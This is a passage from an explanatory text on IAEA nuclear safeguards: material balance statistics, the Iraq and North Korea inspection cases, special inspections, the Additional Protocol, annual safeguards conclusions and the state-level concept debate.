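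A state can probably work out roughly what level the inspectors are using, because its officials can count the cans they measure. This is of limited help, since the state cannot know which cans they will pick. A 50% chance of being caught may also be enough to deter a government that has a lot to lose. If the false cans stay in the store, the state's chance of escaping detection falls with every visit, to one in eight after three visits with independent samples. But repeat visits give little protection against a state that needs only a few weeks to turn the plutonium into a weapon.

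### When the figures do not match

After the count, the agency can close the year's account. Suppose the first part of Norland's plant started the year with 30 tonnes of uranium, received 102 and shipped 100. The books show that 32 tonnes should remain, but the operator finds 31.9. The missing 100 kg is called "material unaccounted for".

A difference like this is normal in a plant that handles powder, because scales are slightly inaccurate and uranium sticks to pipes and filters. The difference can even be negative, meaning the plant seems to have gained uranium. In a store of finished fuel, it should be zero, because an assembly is either there or not.

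The agency therefore asks whether measurement error could explain the difference. Its standard expected error for a uranium fuel plant is 0.3%, or about 300 kg for Norland. This is a standard deviation, which describes how far results typically vary through measurement error alone. A gap of 100 kg is unremarkable, but a loss of 1,875 kg, one significant quantity, would be more than six standard deviations and almost impossible to mistake for error.

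The agency must also decide how large a gap should trigger an investigation. If the threshold were two standard deviations from zero, about one balance in 22 would exceed it even when no material had been removed. At three standard deviations the figure falls to about one in 370, but Norland could then remove 800 kg a year without exceeding the threshold. To catch this, the agency adds up the differences over several years. After three years the total would be 2,400 kg, while the standard deviation would have grown to only about 520 kg if the random errors were independent.

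This test works only if Norland's records are honest. If Norland empties a drum but lists it as full, the books will still balance, and inspectors can find the theft only by measuring that drum. The agency therefore needs random sampling to look for false records, as well as the yearly balance to look for losses hidden in measurement error.

The balance is a much weaker check at a large plutonium plant. The standard expected error for separating plutonium from spent fuel is 1%. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a state could take enough for a bomb without the balance looking unusual. The agency set these error figures in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better, but it would need to be many times more accurate to solve the problem. Closing the account every month helps against a sudden theft, because 1% of a month's plutonium is less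 than 7 kg, which is below one significant quantity, but it helps less against slow removal. The agency therefore has to rely more on cameras, seals and its inspectors' presence at such plants. The cap would allow about 2,680 person-days a year, enough to keep two inspectors there around the clock.

Norland's engineers blamed a faulty scale for their missing uranium. The excuse is plausible because a scale that always reads 1% too high produces an error that repeated weighing cannot remove. Inspectors can easily test it by putting a known weight on the scale, since INFCIRC/153 lets them check the plant's instruments. They can also measure more drums, send samples to Seibersdorf, and ask Norland to correct its reports.

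The agency must tell Norland the results of its inspections. Its technical conclusion for each material balance area is the amount of material unaccounted for, with a margin of error. That figure cannot show whether missing uranium is stuck in a filter or has been taken to a secret workshop. If the scale is accurate and Norland still will not open the storage hall, more measurements in the rest of the plant are unlikely to show what happened to the uranium.

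## Access to undeclared sites: special inspections and the Additional Protocol

Inspectors know about the storage hall that Norland locks at its fuel plant, but a state can also hide work in places it has not declared. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors who visited its main research centre twice a year, even though some of the work took place in other buildings there. The IAEA has two ways to reach places that routine inspections do not cover. It can request a special inspection in any state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but it has rarely done so. The Additional Protocol gives it wider access at short notice, but only in states that have accepted it.

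### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969 and had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Thorne, who led one of the later inspections, wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these took up little more than a quarter of the site. A British minister told Parliament in November 1991 that the agency's reports had shown no significant diversion of the declared material (Hansard, 1991).

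After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers to search the country. Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons. In May 1991 inspectors visited Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, and noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose. Soon after they left the country, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used for its first bombs and then abandoned.

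Iraqi officials kept the second team out of a military camp for three days, and by the time the inspectors got in, the equipment was gone. Three days later they arrived at another camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues drove after it and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. In July, Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment and disclosed nearly 400 tonnes (about 40 significant quantities) of natural uranium that it had never reported.

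Routine inspections had missed all this because they checked the items Iraq had declared, which were mostly where Iraq said they were. The agency assessed each declared facility separately and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. Laura Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, calls this a practical limit rather than a legal one. She was a senior lawyer at the agency for many years, so she has some interest in showing that its powers were always adequate.

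Inspectors were also not allowed to consider press reports, according to Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections*. The press had reported Iraqi nuclear smuggling, and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it suspected a weapons programme, but the agency gave Iraq no extra scrutiny. It had never encountered a major deliberate violation and did not expect one. Baute (2004), who ran the agency's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that governments shared this assumption.

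Even the declared material was less secure than the inspection reports suggested. Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to take all of the country's inspected highly enriched uranium after a routine visit in November 1990, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. They meant to have it ready for a weapon by April 1991, and with two inspections a year, the next one might not have come until May.

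### How a special inspection works

INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements, already gave the agency a way to ask for more access. Paragraph 73 allows a special inspection to check a special report, which a state must send after an unusual event such as a loss of material. It also allows one, without proof of cheating, if the agency considers the state's information, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, "not adequate" for the agency to do its job. An inspection is special if it exceeds the routine limit on inspection days or involves access to places or information beyond those agreed.

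Suppose the agency tells Norland that a faulty scale does not explain its missing uranium. Under paragraph 77, the two sides must consult immediately. After that, the agency may add inspection days at the places it already visits, but it needs Norland's agreement to enter the storage hall. Norland can refuse, ask the Board to discuss the disagreement, and then go to arbitration, which might last for months.

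Paragraph 18 gives the Board a way around this delay. After a report from the Director General, the Board can decide that opening the hall is "essential and urgent" for verifying that no material has gone to weapons. It can then call on Norland to open the hall at once, even if arbitration has begun. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (Arms Control Law, 2014) quotes David Fischer, a historian of the agency, who records that the West European delegations accepted during the negotiations that such a decision would remove any limit on access. That is strong evidence of what the text means, because these delegations represented some of the governments most anxious to restrict inspectors.

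Norland can still refuse to let the inspectors in, but it would then be defying a decision of the Board. The Board could find that the agency is unable to verify Norland's material and report this to the Security Council.

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make sure that all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities was under safeguards, whether or not the state had declared it. Two months later Romania's new government asked for a special inspection of its own country, after discovering that scientists under the former communist regime had secretly experimented with reprocessing. Inspectors confirmed that the scientists had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). A significant quantity is 80,000 times that amount. The Board thanked Romania and reported the case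 to the Security Council "for information purposes".

Romania's request showed that a special inspection need not be hostile. But the new government had good reason to expose its predecessor, so the case was weak evidence of what would happen when a government wanted to keep inspectors out.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. Its first declaration listed a small reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger reactors under construction, and an almost finished "Radiochemical Laboratory" that was in fact a reprocessing plant. North Korea said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium.

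The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left from separating it. Nuclear fuel changes in composition as it spends time in a reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match, but these samples did not. Hans Blix, then Director General, compared them to two mismatched gloves in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA (1993)). There should have been other waste that matched the declared plutonium, and other plutonium that matched the declared waste. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but the inspectors could not tell from them whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

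The missing waste was easier to look for than the missing plutonium, because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while separating one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 North Korea let two officials briefly visit a building near the reprocessing plant. They saw one storey containing some military equipment, but satellite photographs taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Other photographs showed that North Korea was covering a second site with earth, removing the road to it and planting trees. The second site's layout closely resembled that of a waste store that inspectors knew at Tuwaitha.

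Blix first asked for an informal visit to both sites, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept than a special inspection. North Korea objected to the use of American photographs and said the sites were military. The agency replied that a military presence did not exempt a site from inspection, and later offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two sites, along with records that might explain the mismatch. North Korea's atomic energy minister came to Vienna with experts but offered no access. The Board then met in closed session, where the staff presented the sample results and satellite images. On 25 February the Board declared access "essential and urgent", without a vote, and told Blix to report back within a month.

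North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. Two days later it announced that it would withdraw from the NPT, blaming American nuclear threats and bias in the Secretariat. Blix answered that the safeguards agreement would remain in force during the three-month notice period. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) conveyed both findings to the Security Council.

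Blix told the Security Council that safeguards would need its backing to stay credible when a state resisted them. On 11 May 1993 the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained (UN Security Council, *Resolution 825*, 1993).

The United States then took over most of the bargaining. In June 1993, a day before North Korea's withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States persuaded it to suspend the withdrawal and accept normal inspections of seven declared sites. The two suspected waste stores stayed closed to inspectors. In spring 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the small reactor's fuel in a way that made it almost impossible to work out the reactor's history, which could have helped show how much plutonium it had produced. The Board cut off technical assistance, and North Korea left the agency.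 The United States proposed sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war.

A visit by former President Jimmy Carter reopened talks, and in October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA inspection in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors costing about $4 billion. It did not have to satisfy inspectors about its 1992 declaration until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. Fischer reports that people expected this to take at least five to seven years.

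The IAEA still could not verify North Korea's declaration about a decade after the dispute began. North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Laboratory analysis exposed North Korea's false declaration within months of the first inspection, and the Board endorsed Blix's request within four days. But North Korea never let inspectors into the two sites. The Agreed Framework, which compensated North Korea for stopping, did more to limit its plutonium than the special inspection procedure did.

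### Why the agency has hardly used special inspections since

Fisher and Mayhew write in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* that by 2022 the agency had not again invoked its right to a special inspection, a right they call "profoundly politicised". In 1997, Fischer had already described the procedure as very confrontational. Its best-known use ended in a nuclear crisis, so a request now looks like an accusation that a state is building a bomb, even though the legal test is only that the state's information is inadequate.

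A Director General also has to consider that if a state refuses a special inspection, he will probably have to go to the Board, and the Board may have to go to the Security Council. If the Council then does nothing, other governments will see that refusing has few consequences. He can avoid this by continuing to ask for voluntary visits, which a state can turn down without openly defying the Board. But these requests can go on for years, which gives the state time to remove evidence.

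In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, discussed Syria, where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor. He argued that in November 2008 the Board should have given Syria 30 days to provide access, and asked for a special inspection if it refused. This would at least have forced Syria to choose between opening the sites and clearly breaking its safeguards agreement.

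A 30-day deadline would also have given Syria another month to clean up. Goldschmidt notes that Syria had levelled ground and removed large containers soon after the agency first asked for access. But the inspectors had already waited months, and some evidence, such as a large store of waste or uranium particles in soil, is hard to remove completely.

A special inspection might drive a state out of the NPT, and the agency would then lose the access it already has. The North Korean case supports this concern, but it is weak evidence for a general rule. North Korea was unusually isolated and probably had plutonium to hide, so it might have responded the same way to any demand that threatened to expose it. Most governments have more to lose from leaving the treaty than North Korea did.

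Fisher and Mayhew warn that the right to special inspections could weaken from lack of use. Each year without one makes the next request look more extraordinary. The agency could reduce this problem by requesting special inspections over smaller questions, where a government could agree without much embarrassment. But few governments would want to go first, because they would be compared with North Korea.

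### What needed new consent

Meanwhile, the agency looked for ways to find secret activities without causing a crisis each time. At the end of 1993 the Secretariat began a reform called Programme 93+2, and in 1995 it presented its proposals to the Board in two parts.

The first part contained measures that existing comprehensive agreements already allowed. Inspectors could take environmental samples at places they were already entitled to visit and make more use of unannounced inspections. The Secretariat could also combine everything it knew about a country, including published information, rather than judge each plant separately.

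Environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces, had already proved useful in Iraq. If a plant has declared enrichment only up to 4% and a cloth picks up uranium particles enriched to 60%, the operator has to explain them. Particles can survive careful cleaning, but they can also arrive on second-hand equipment, so a sample may not show who enriched the uranium or where.

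The second part of the programme needed states' consent because it went beyond nuclear material and the agreed inspection points. A workshop that makes centrifuge parts may contain no uranium, so INFCIRC/153 did not require a state to declare it. The Board turned this part into a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, and approved it in May 1997. Adopting a protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought one into force.

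Norland would have 180 days after its Protocol took effect to make a much wider declaration. It would have to describe every building on its nuclear sites and report its uranium mines, its plans for the next ten years, and its fuel-cycle research, including work that used no nuclear material. It would also have to identify factories making certain sensitive equipment, such as centrifuge rotors, and report exports of such equipment. A government could still lie, but it would have to keep many more statements consistent with one another and with evidence from suppliers, scientists and satellite images.

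Preparing the wider declaration can also make a government examine its own nuclear activities. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Protocol, South Korea told the agency that its scientists had carried out undeclared laboratory experiments, including uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. Goldschmidt thinks some of South Korea's earlier actions could be read as attempts at concealment, so the disclosure was not simply an act of good faith. But it revealed work that ordinary inspections had missed.

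### Access at 24 hours' or 2 hours' notice

The Protocol's inspections are called "complementary access", and the agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of them. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see any other building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Norland would therefore have to open its storage hall even if the facility attachment did not list it.

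| | Special inspection | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agency has the right | Every state with a comprehensive agreement | States with an Additional Protocol in force |
| Grounds | The agency considers the state's information inadequate | Checking for undeclared material at nuclear sites; resolving a question or inconsistency at most other places |
| Notice | No fixed period; the two sides must consult first | 24 hours, or 2 hours during a visit to the same site |
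| If the state objects | The Board can declare access essential and urgent | The state must still open its nuclear sites, but can offer alternatives at some other places if it cannot provide access |

The main advantage of complementary access is that the agency can visit a building on a nuclear site without suggesting that the state has done anything wrong, and without the Board having to discuss it. Inspectors can look around, measure radiation and take environmental samples.

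The agency may not use this right "mechanistically or systematically" to check everything a state has declared. At a place the state has not listed, inspectors must start with environmental samples. If the results do not settle the question, they may also look around, measure radiation and use other methods the state agrees to. A state that cannot let them in must try to satisfy them another way, perhaps at a neighbouring location. States can also arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment to protect commercial secrets or weapons-related knowledge, as long as the inspectors can still do their job.

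Baute argues that if inspectors had had these powers in 1991, Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is convincing, because inspectors already had a reason to be on that site. The Protocol might have helped less at Tarmiya, which Iraq presented as an ordinary factory. The agency would first have needed a reason to suspect it, so Baute treats open sources and tips from other governments as just as important as access.

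### Why some states have declined

Some governments ask why the Protocol is necessary if the agency already has the right to look for undeclared material. Rockwood, the primary author of the Model Additional Protocol according to PNNL's *Transcript of Interview with Laura Rockwood* (2006), answers that the comprehensive safeguards agreement grants this right but provides few tools besides special inspections. The Protocol makes access more routine and reliable.

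Critics turn this argument around and say that without a Protocol the agency should check only what a state declares. Rockwood notes that the negotiators of INFCIRC/153 rejected a proposal to limit inspection to material "reported upon by the state concerned". Arms Control Law cites Fischer's account that routine inspections had concentrated on declared locations. Rockwood agrees that this was the practice, but practice does not settle what the agreement permits. Her reading of the text is stronger, though her critics are right that a general duty to look for undeclared material does not give inspectors a right to enter any particular building.

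A narrower objection is that the agency may follow up signs of secret work but may not look for them. Blix answered this in 1995 with the old joke about a man who searches for his lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. He also admitted that no system could prove with certainty that a country had no secret activities.

Brazil and Argentina have declined the Protocol for different reasons. Both consider their joint inspectorate, ABACC, sufficient. Since the early 1990s, ABACC inspectors from each country have checked the other's plants alongside the IAEA. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge technology and its nuclear submarine programme, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further non-proliferation restrictions until the nuclear-armed powers made progress on disarmament. Argentina has been less hostile to the Protocol, but it shares a safeguards agreement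 with Brazil and is reluctant to act alone.

Mutual inspections by Argentina and Brazil did much to end their nuclear rivalry. However, ABACC mainly checks declared material, so it does not replace the Additional Protocol's wider declarations or its access to other buildings. Managed access should answer much of Brazil's concern about industrial secrets, since inspectors can take a sample near a centrifuge without seeing its design. Brazil's complaint about disarmament is harder to answer on its merits, but staying out of the Protocol puts little pressure on Washington or Moscow and mostly reduces the assurance available to Brazil's neighbours.

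Egypt says it should not accept more obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT with an uninspected nuclear programme. Egypt reasonably resents this inequality, and withholding its signature is one of its few remaining forms of pressure. But Egypt's record strengthens the case for closer inspection. In 2005 the agency reported that Egypt had failed to declare 67 kg of a uranium compound, some fuel rods enriched to 10%, and experiments that continued until 2003. Egypt said it had misunderstood its obligations for small research quantities, and the agency found no sign of military involvement. Goldschmidt urged Egypt to adopt the Protocol promptly and to apply its terms voluntarily until then.

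Iran signed a Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it, and has not applied it since February 2021. Because the Protocol is voluntary, a government with a secret programme can decline it and give the same stated reasons as Brazil or Egypt. If the agency then suspects an undeclared site and the government refuses access, the agency's only remaining option is a special inspection.

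## How the Secretariat reaches its conclusions about a state

Inspectors come back from Norland's fuel plant with measurements, samples and notes on anything unusual. The Secretariat combines these with everything else it knows about Norland and decides how much it can vouch for. Once a year it states the result as one of a few standard conclusions, which is usually all the public learns.

### Comparing declarations with other evidence

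The state evaluation group for Norland mostly looks for places where Norland's declarations do not fit the other evidence. Suppose Norland has declared no work on centrifuges, but customs data show a local company importing strong metal tubes of a size suitable for them. The tubes may be for the oil industry. The group can ask Norland about them, look for a factory in satellite images and, if Norland has an Additional Protocol, propose a visit.

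Analysts have far more published information than they can read. The agency uses machine learning to help collect it, but an analyst still validates what the software finds. In the year to June 2025, the agency also authorised software to review surveillance images at seven Canadian facilities, which saves inspectors many hours of checking images that show no activity.

The group also prepares for cheating that nobody suspects. Through acquisition path analysis, it lists the technically plausible ways in which Norland could get enough material for a bomb. Norland could divert uranium from its fuel plant and enrich it further in a secret plant, or it could mine, convert and enrich uranium entirely in secret. The group estimates how long each path would take, given Norland's industry and know-how. The IAEA calls a path near-term if it would take two years or less, medium-term if two to five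 years, and long-term if more than five.

Short paths get higher detection goals, especially if they involve plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. The group sets a target for detecting each step and chooses activities to meet it. Inspectors can check whether uranium has been removed from Norland's fuel plant by measuring drums. They cannot take measurements at a secret enrichment plant, so the group relies on short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol and on staff in Vienna who search images, publications and trade data. The analysis covers only what Norland could do, and the staff are not supposed to guess whether its government wants a bomb.

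### What governments see and what the public sees

After senior managers have reviewed the evaluations, the Director General sends the Board the Safeguards Implementation Report, which covers the previous calendar year. At the Board's June discussion, governors comment on the report, take note of it and decide whether to publish part of it. They do not vote on the conclusion about each country. In June 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), asked for the release of a background section, a summary and the Safeguards Statement, which gives the conclusions.

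The full text of the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) is for governments only. Its cover is marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only", although the blog Arms Control Law put it online about two months later. The Secretariat does not share its evaluation of each state, and even the state concerned does not normally see it.

This secrecy comes from the safeguards agreements. INFCIRC/153 forbids the agency to publish what it learns through inspections or pass it to other states. The agency may give the Board specific information, but only as far as safeguards work requires, and the Board may publish a summary of a state's nuclear material if the state agrees. Industrial countries would probably not have opened their plants without such a rule. But it also prevents outside experts from checking how the staff weighed the evidence.

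Confidentiality seems to hold best for states whose cases are not in dispute. The Director General reports separately on the most disputed cases, and those reports reach the press quickly. For example, Reuters saw a confidential report about an Iranian enrichment plant on the day of its release, 13 November 2026, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

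### The grades of conclusion

If the Secretariat finds no sign that a state with a comprehensive agreement has diverted declared material, it concludes that the declared material remained in peaceful activities. The "broader conclusion" extends this to all nuclear material in the country. To draw it, the Secretariat must also have finished looking for undeclared material and activities and found no sign of them. It does so only for states with an Additional Protocol in force, because it has too little information and access in other states. The Secretariat must reach its conclusions afresh every year.

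The table's figures for 2024 come from the IAEA and from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. Those for 2025 come from a summary by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority of the statement the IAEA published in June 2026.

| Arrangement | Conclusion | States, 2024 | States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 | 75 |
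| | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 61 | 63 |
| | None | 1 | 0 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 31 | 32 |
| | The same, except at some sites hit by military attack | 0 | 1 |
| | None | 14 | 11 |
| Item-specific agreement | Safeguarded material and items remained in peaceful activities | 3 | 3 |
| Voluntary offer agreement | Safeguarded material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or was properly withdrawn | 5 | 5 |
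| Total | | 190 | 190 |

In both years 182 states had comprehensive agreements. The number that also had an Additional Protocol rose from 137 to 138 when Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought one into force. The totals leave out Taiwan, although the agency inspects it, and North Korea, where the agency cannot carry out inspections. Three more NPT parties had no safeguards agreement in force, so the Secretariat could not draw any conclusions about them. Guinea and Somalia have since brought agreements into force, which leaves only Equatorial Guinea without one.

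Iran is the exception because of the sites attacked in June 2025. The Secretariat could not vouch for material, including highly enriched uranium, at several affected sites because Iran had not let inspectors verify it. It could still vouch for declared material at the unaffected sites.

All the states with no conclusion in the table had the original version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends even the duty to send a first report on nuclear material. The Secretariat still gave them all the lower grade for 2023, but it stopped for 2024, saying that it could no longer draw a credible conclusion. The number of states under safeguards without a conclusion therefore rose from zero to 15 in a year, although their behaviour had not changed. The correction was sensible because the earlier conclusions had rested on very little evidence. It may also have encouraged governments to accept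 the stricter version of the protocol, and by the end of 2025 only 11 states had not done so.

The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained almost 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. Xinhua says the work took place in 191 states, but that is probably the number of states with safeguards agreements in force, which includes North Korea.

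The IAEA's use of satellite images has grown much faster, from 1,768 acquired in 2023 to more than 2,800 in 2025. In 2023, it counted 1,367 facilities and other locations under safeguards, which held almost 236,000 significant quantities of nuclear material.

### Why a missing broader conclusion is not an accusation

In 2025, 107 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements did not have the broader conclusion. The Secretariat singled out only one of them, Iran, as a proliferation concern.

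Of the 107 states, 44 get the lower grade because they have no Additional Protocol. Brazil is one of them, and would get the lower grade even if it accounted for all its uranium. The other 63 have a Protocol, but the Secretariat has not finished evaluating them. An evaluation can take many years, because the state has to make a much wider declaration and the staff have to work through the questions it raises. Morocco first received the broader conclusion for 2024, thirteen years after its Protocol took effect.

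A state can also lack the conclusion through no fault of its own. The Secretariat could not draw it about Ukraine for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of the declared material. The Secretariat found no sign of a proliferation concern, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (European External Action Service, 2026).

Governments treat the broader conclusion as a mark of good standing. Japan's regulator points out that Japan has received it every year since 2003. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates presents it as the agency's "highest" assurance. If some countries advertise their grade, others will look worse without it. The lower grade also covers very different situations, so a reader of the public statement cannot tell a small country that is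 slow with its paperwork from one whose answers have begun to worry the staff.

The broader conclusion means that the staff looked for signs of secret work and found none. It does not prove that a state is innocent, and its value depends on how well the staff could look. Rockwood recalls that by early 2003 the agency had searched Iraq with exceptional powers and found no sign of a revived weapons programme. That finding turned out to be right. An evaluation based on a few inspections and some satellite images deserves less confidence, even if the published wording is the same.

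### The plan to treat each state as a whole

The reforms of the 1990s let the staff evaluate a country as a whole, and in 2002 the Secretariat began using that evaluation to decide how much to inspect. Under these "integrated safeguards", a state with the broader conclusion could have fewer inspections at its less sensitive plants. If the staff were satisfied that a country had no secret reprocessing, for example, they could inspect a power reactor once a year instead of four times. The Board took note of the plan and the Secretariat went ahead. By the end of 2024 it was applying integrated safeguards in 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion.

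In 2005 the Secretariat started calling this way of evaluating and planning the "state-level concept". In 2010 the Department of Safeguards completed a long-term plan to extend it to all states. The department had a static budget and a growing workload, and wanted to concentrate on places where inspections would achieve most. Its older method prescribed much the same inspections for every plant of a given type. This was predictable and looked fair, but it meant inspectors went repeatedly to countries with many plants, such as Japan and Canada, whether or not there was much reason to worry about them.

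Russia challenged the plan in 2012. Foreign Policy Blogs (2012), summarising work by the safeguards analyst Mark Hibbs, also names Argentina and Brazil among the governments in conflict with the agency over it. The United States and several other countries supported the Secretariat.

The critics worried mainly that if staff could decide country by country how much to inspect, political opinions about a government might influence them. The Secretariat had not clearly defined the plan's objectives or the information it would count as relevant, and some delegates suspected it of making decisions "behind closed doors". They also asked why it thought it could proceed without the approval of the Board or the General Conference.

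Russia was particularly uneasy about intelligence from other governments. In November 2011 Yukiya Amano, then Director General, had published a detailed account of suspected weapons work in Iran that relied partly on such intelligence, and the Russian foreign ministry had attacked it as prejudiced. If intelligence also affected routine planning, a rival's intelligence could lead to inspections in a country without anyone having to defend the evidence in public.

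The third objection was unequal treatment. Two countries with identical fuel plants might get different numbers of inspections because the staff trusted one government more. Argentina and Brazil, which had declined the Additional Protocol, faced the further risk that the agency would use the new approach to press for the access that the protocol grants.

Russia was an odd leader for this campaign. It had supported the earlier reforms, and the plan would hardly have affected its own plants because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it has no comprehensive agreement. Rockwood, then still at the agency, found its reasons "not entirely apparent" and mentions reports that unrelated political disputes made the debate worse. Hibbs (2012) correctly predicted in *Russia's Safeguards Problem* that the trouble would probably last beyond mid-2013.

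Russia's objections could be right whatever its motives were. The complaint about unequal treatment is the weakest. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency already had to concentrate on material that a state could readily turn into a bomb, and to take account of the state's fuel cycle and the quality of its accounting, so countries with different nuclear industries were never going to get identical inspections. The complaint about discretion is stronger. A government's "cooperation", for instance, is hard to measure, and an official who dislikes a government may sincerely find it uncooperative.

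### What the two reports answered and what the Board accepted

In September 2012 the General Conference did not stop the plan but asked Director General Amano to explain it to the Board. He replied the following August with an eleven-page document, the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), which described how safeguards had evolved and how the staff wrote an approach for each state. Many Governors supported him, but the critics were not satisfied, and he promised a second document after more consultation.

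The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) runs to more than 150 paragraphs. In it Amano limited the characteristics of a state that the staff may consider to six factors:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its accounting system
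- the agency's ability to use particular safeguards measures there
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation on safeguards
- the agency's experience of applying safeguards in the state

The list does not include a country's form of government, its alliances or its presumed intentions. Amano also gave assurances that the concept created no new rights or duties, that the agency would apply it only within each state's existing agreement, and that it was not a substitute for an Additional Protocol.

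These answers dealt fairly well with the fear of new legal obligations. They did less to address the concern about discretion, because at least the last two factors still require judgement. Amano conceded little on intelligence. The Secretariat would keep accepting information from other governments but would use it only for safeguards. The Iraqi and North Korean cases had shown that giving up this information would be a serious loss.

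The Board took note of the first report in 2013 and the second in 2014. Taking note means only that the Governors have received the information, so critics can still say the Board never approved the state-level concept, and the Secretariat can say the Board never told it to stop. The General Conference went slightly further by welcoming the clarifications, and it recorded Amano's assurances in its resolution. Russia kept up its criticism, as *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs, November 2014) describes.

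Rockwood had feared that the Board might accept the argument that the agency should check only declared material in states without an Additional Protocol. The Board did not accept it, and the agency still looks for undeclared material in states that have only a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

### How the agency applies the concept now

The Secretariat began with the countries where it expected the least resistance. By 2016 it had updated the plans for the 53 states that were under integrated safeguards in 2014, according to NTI, and it then wrote plans for many others. Different evaluation groups did this work somewhat differently, so the critics' objection had some merit, because two similar countries might be treated differently by accident.

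The Secretariat ran a project from 2019 to 2023 to fix this. Staff now assess every country's technical capabilities in a standard way, use common detection goals, and follow internal instructions for setting targets. By mid-2025 they had applied the revised method to 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. The expected number of yearly field activities fell or stayed the same for almost all of these states and rose slightly for a few.

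The IAEA says this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". Standard rules make favouritism harder, and Russia itself supplied experts for the work on estimating how long a secret plant would take. But a government can discuss only its own plan with the Secretariat and cannot compare it with its neighbour's. Confidentiality protects both countries' industrial secrets but also prevents either from checking that the staff treated them alike.

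The dispute gives some idea of how much the Secretariat can decide by itself. For a decade, while the main effect was fewer inspections for countries with clean records, governments let it choose its methods with little more than a note from the Board. They intervened when it proposed to use the same judgement everywhere, in terms it had not defined. They demanded explanations and assurances but still left decisions about individual countries to the staff. The argument went on for two years and left the Secretariat with a lasting obligation to keep the Board informed.

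The Secretariat arguably made a bolder judgement when it stopped drawing conclusions for states with the original small quantities protocol, because it withdrew an assurance those states had previously received. Yet in June 2026 the European Union and Australia responded by urging the remaining states to update their protocols. The Secretariat had applied the same rule to every state with the original protocol, which the Board had called a weakness in 2005. Governments seem to accept an unwelcome technical judgement more easily when they can see the rule behind it and have already endorsed its purpose.

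The Secretariat has yet to prove the state-level concept in the hardest cases, which are states that lack the broader conclusion. It is still adapting the revised method for these states, including those without an Additional Protocol, such as Argentina and Brazil.

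## How the Board finds non-compliance and reports to the Security Council

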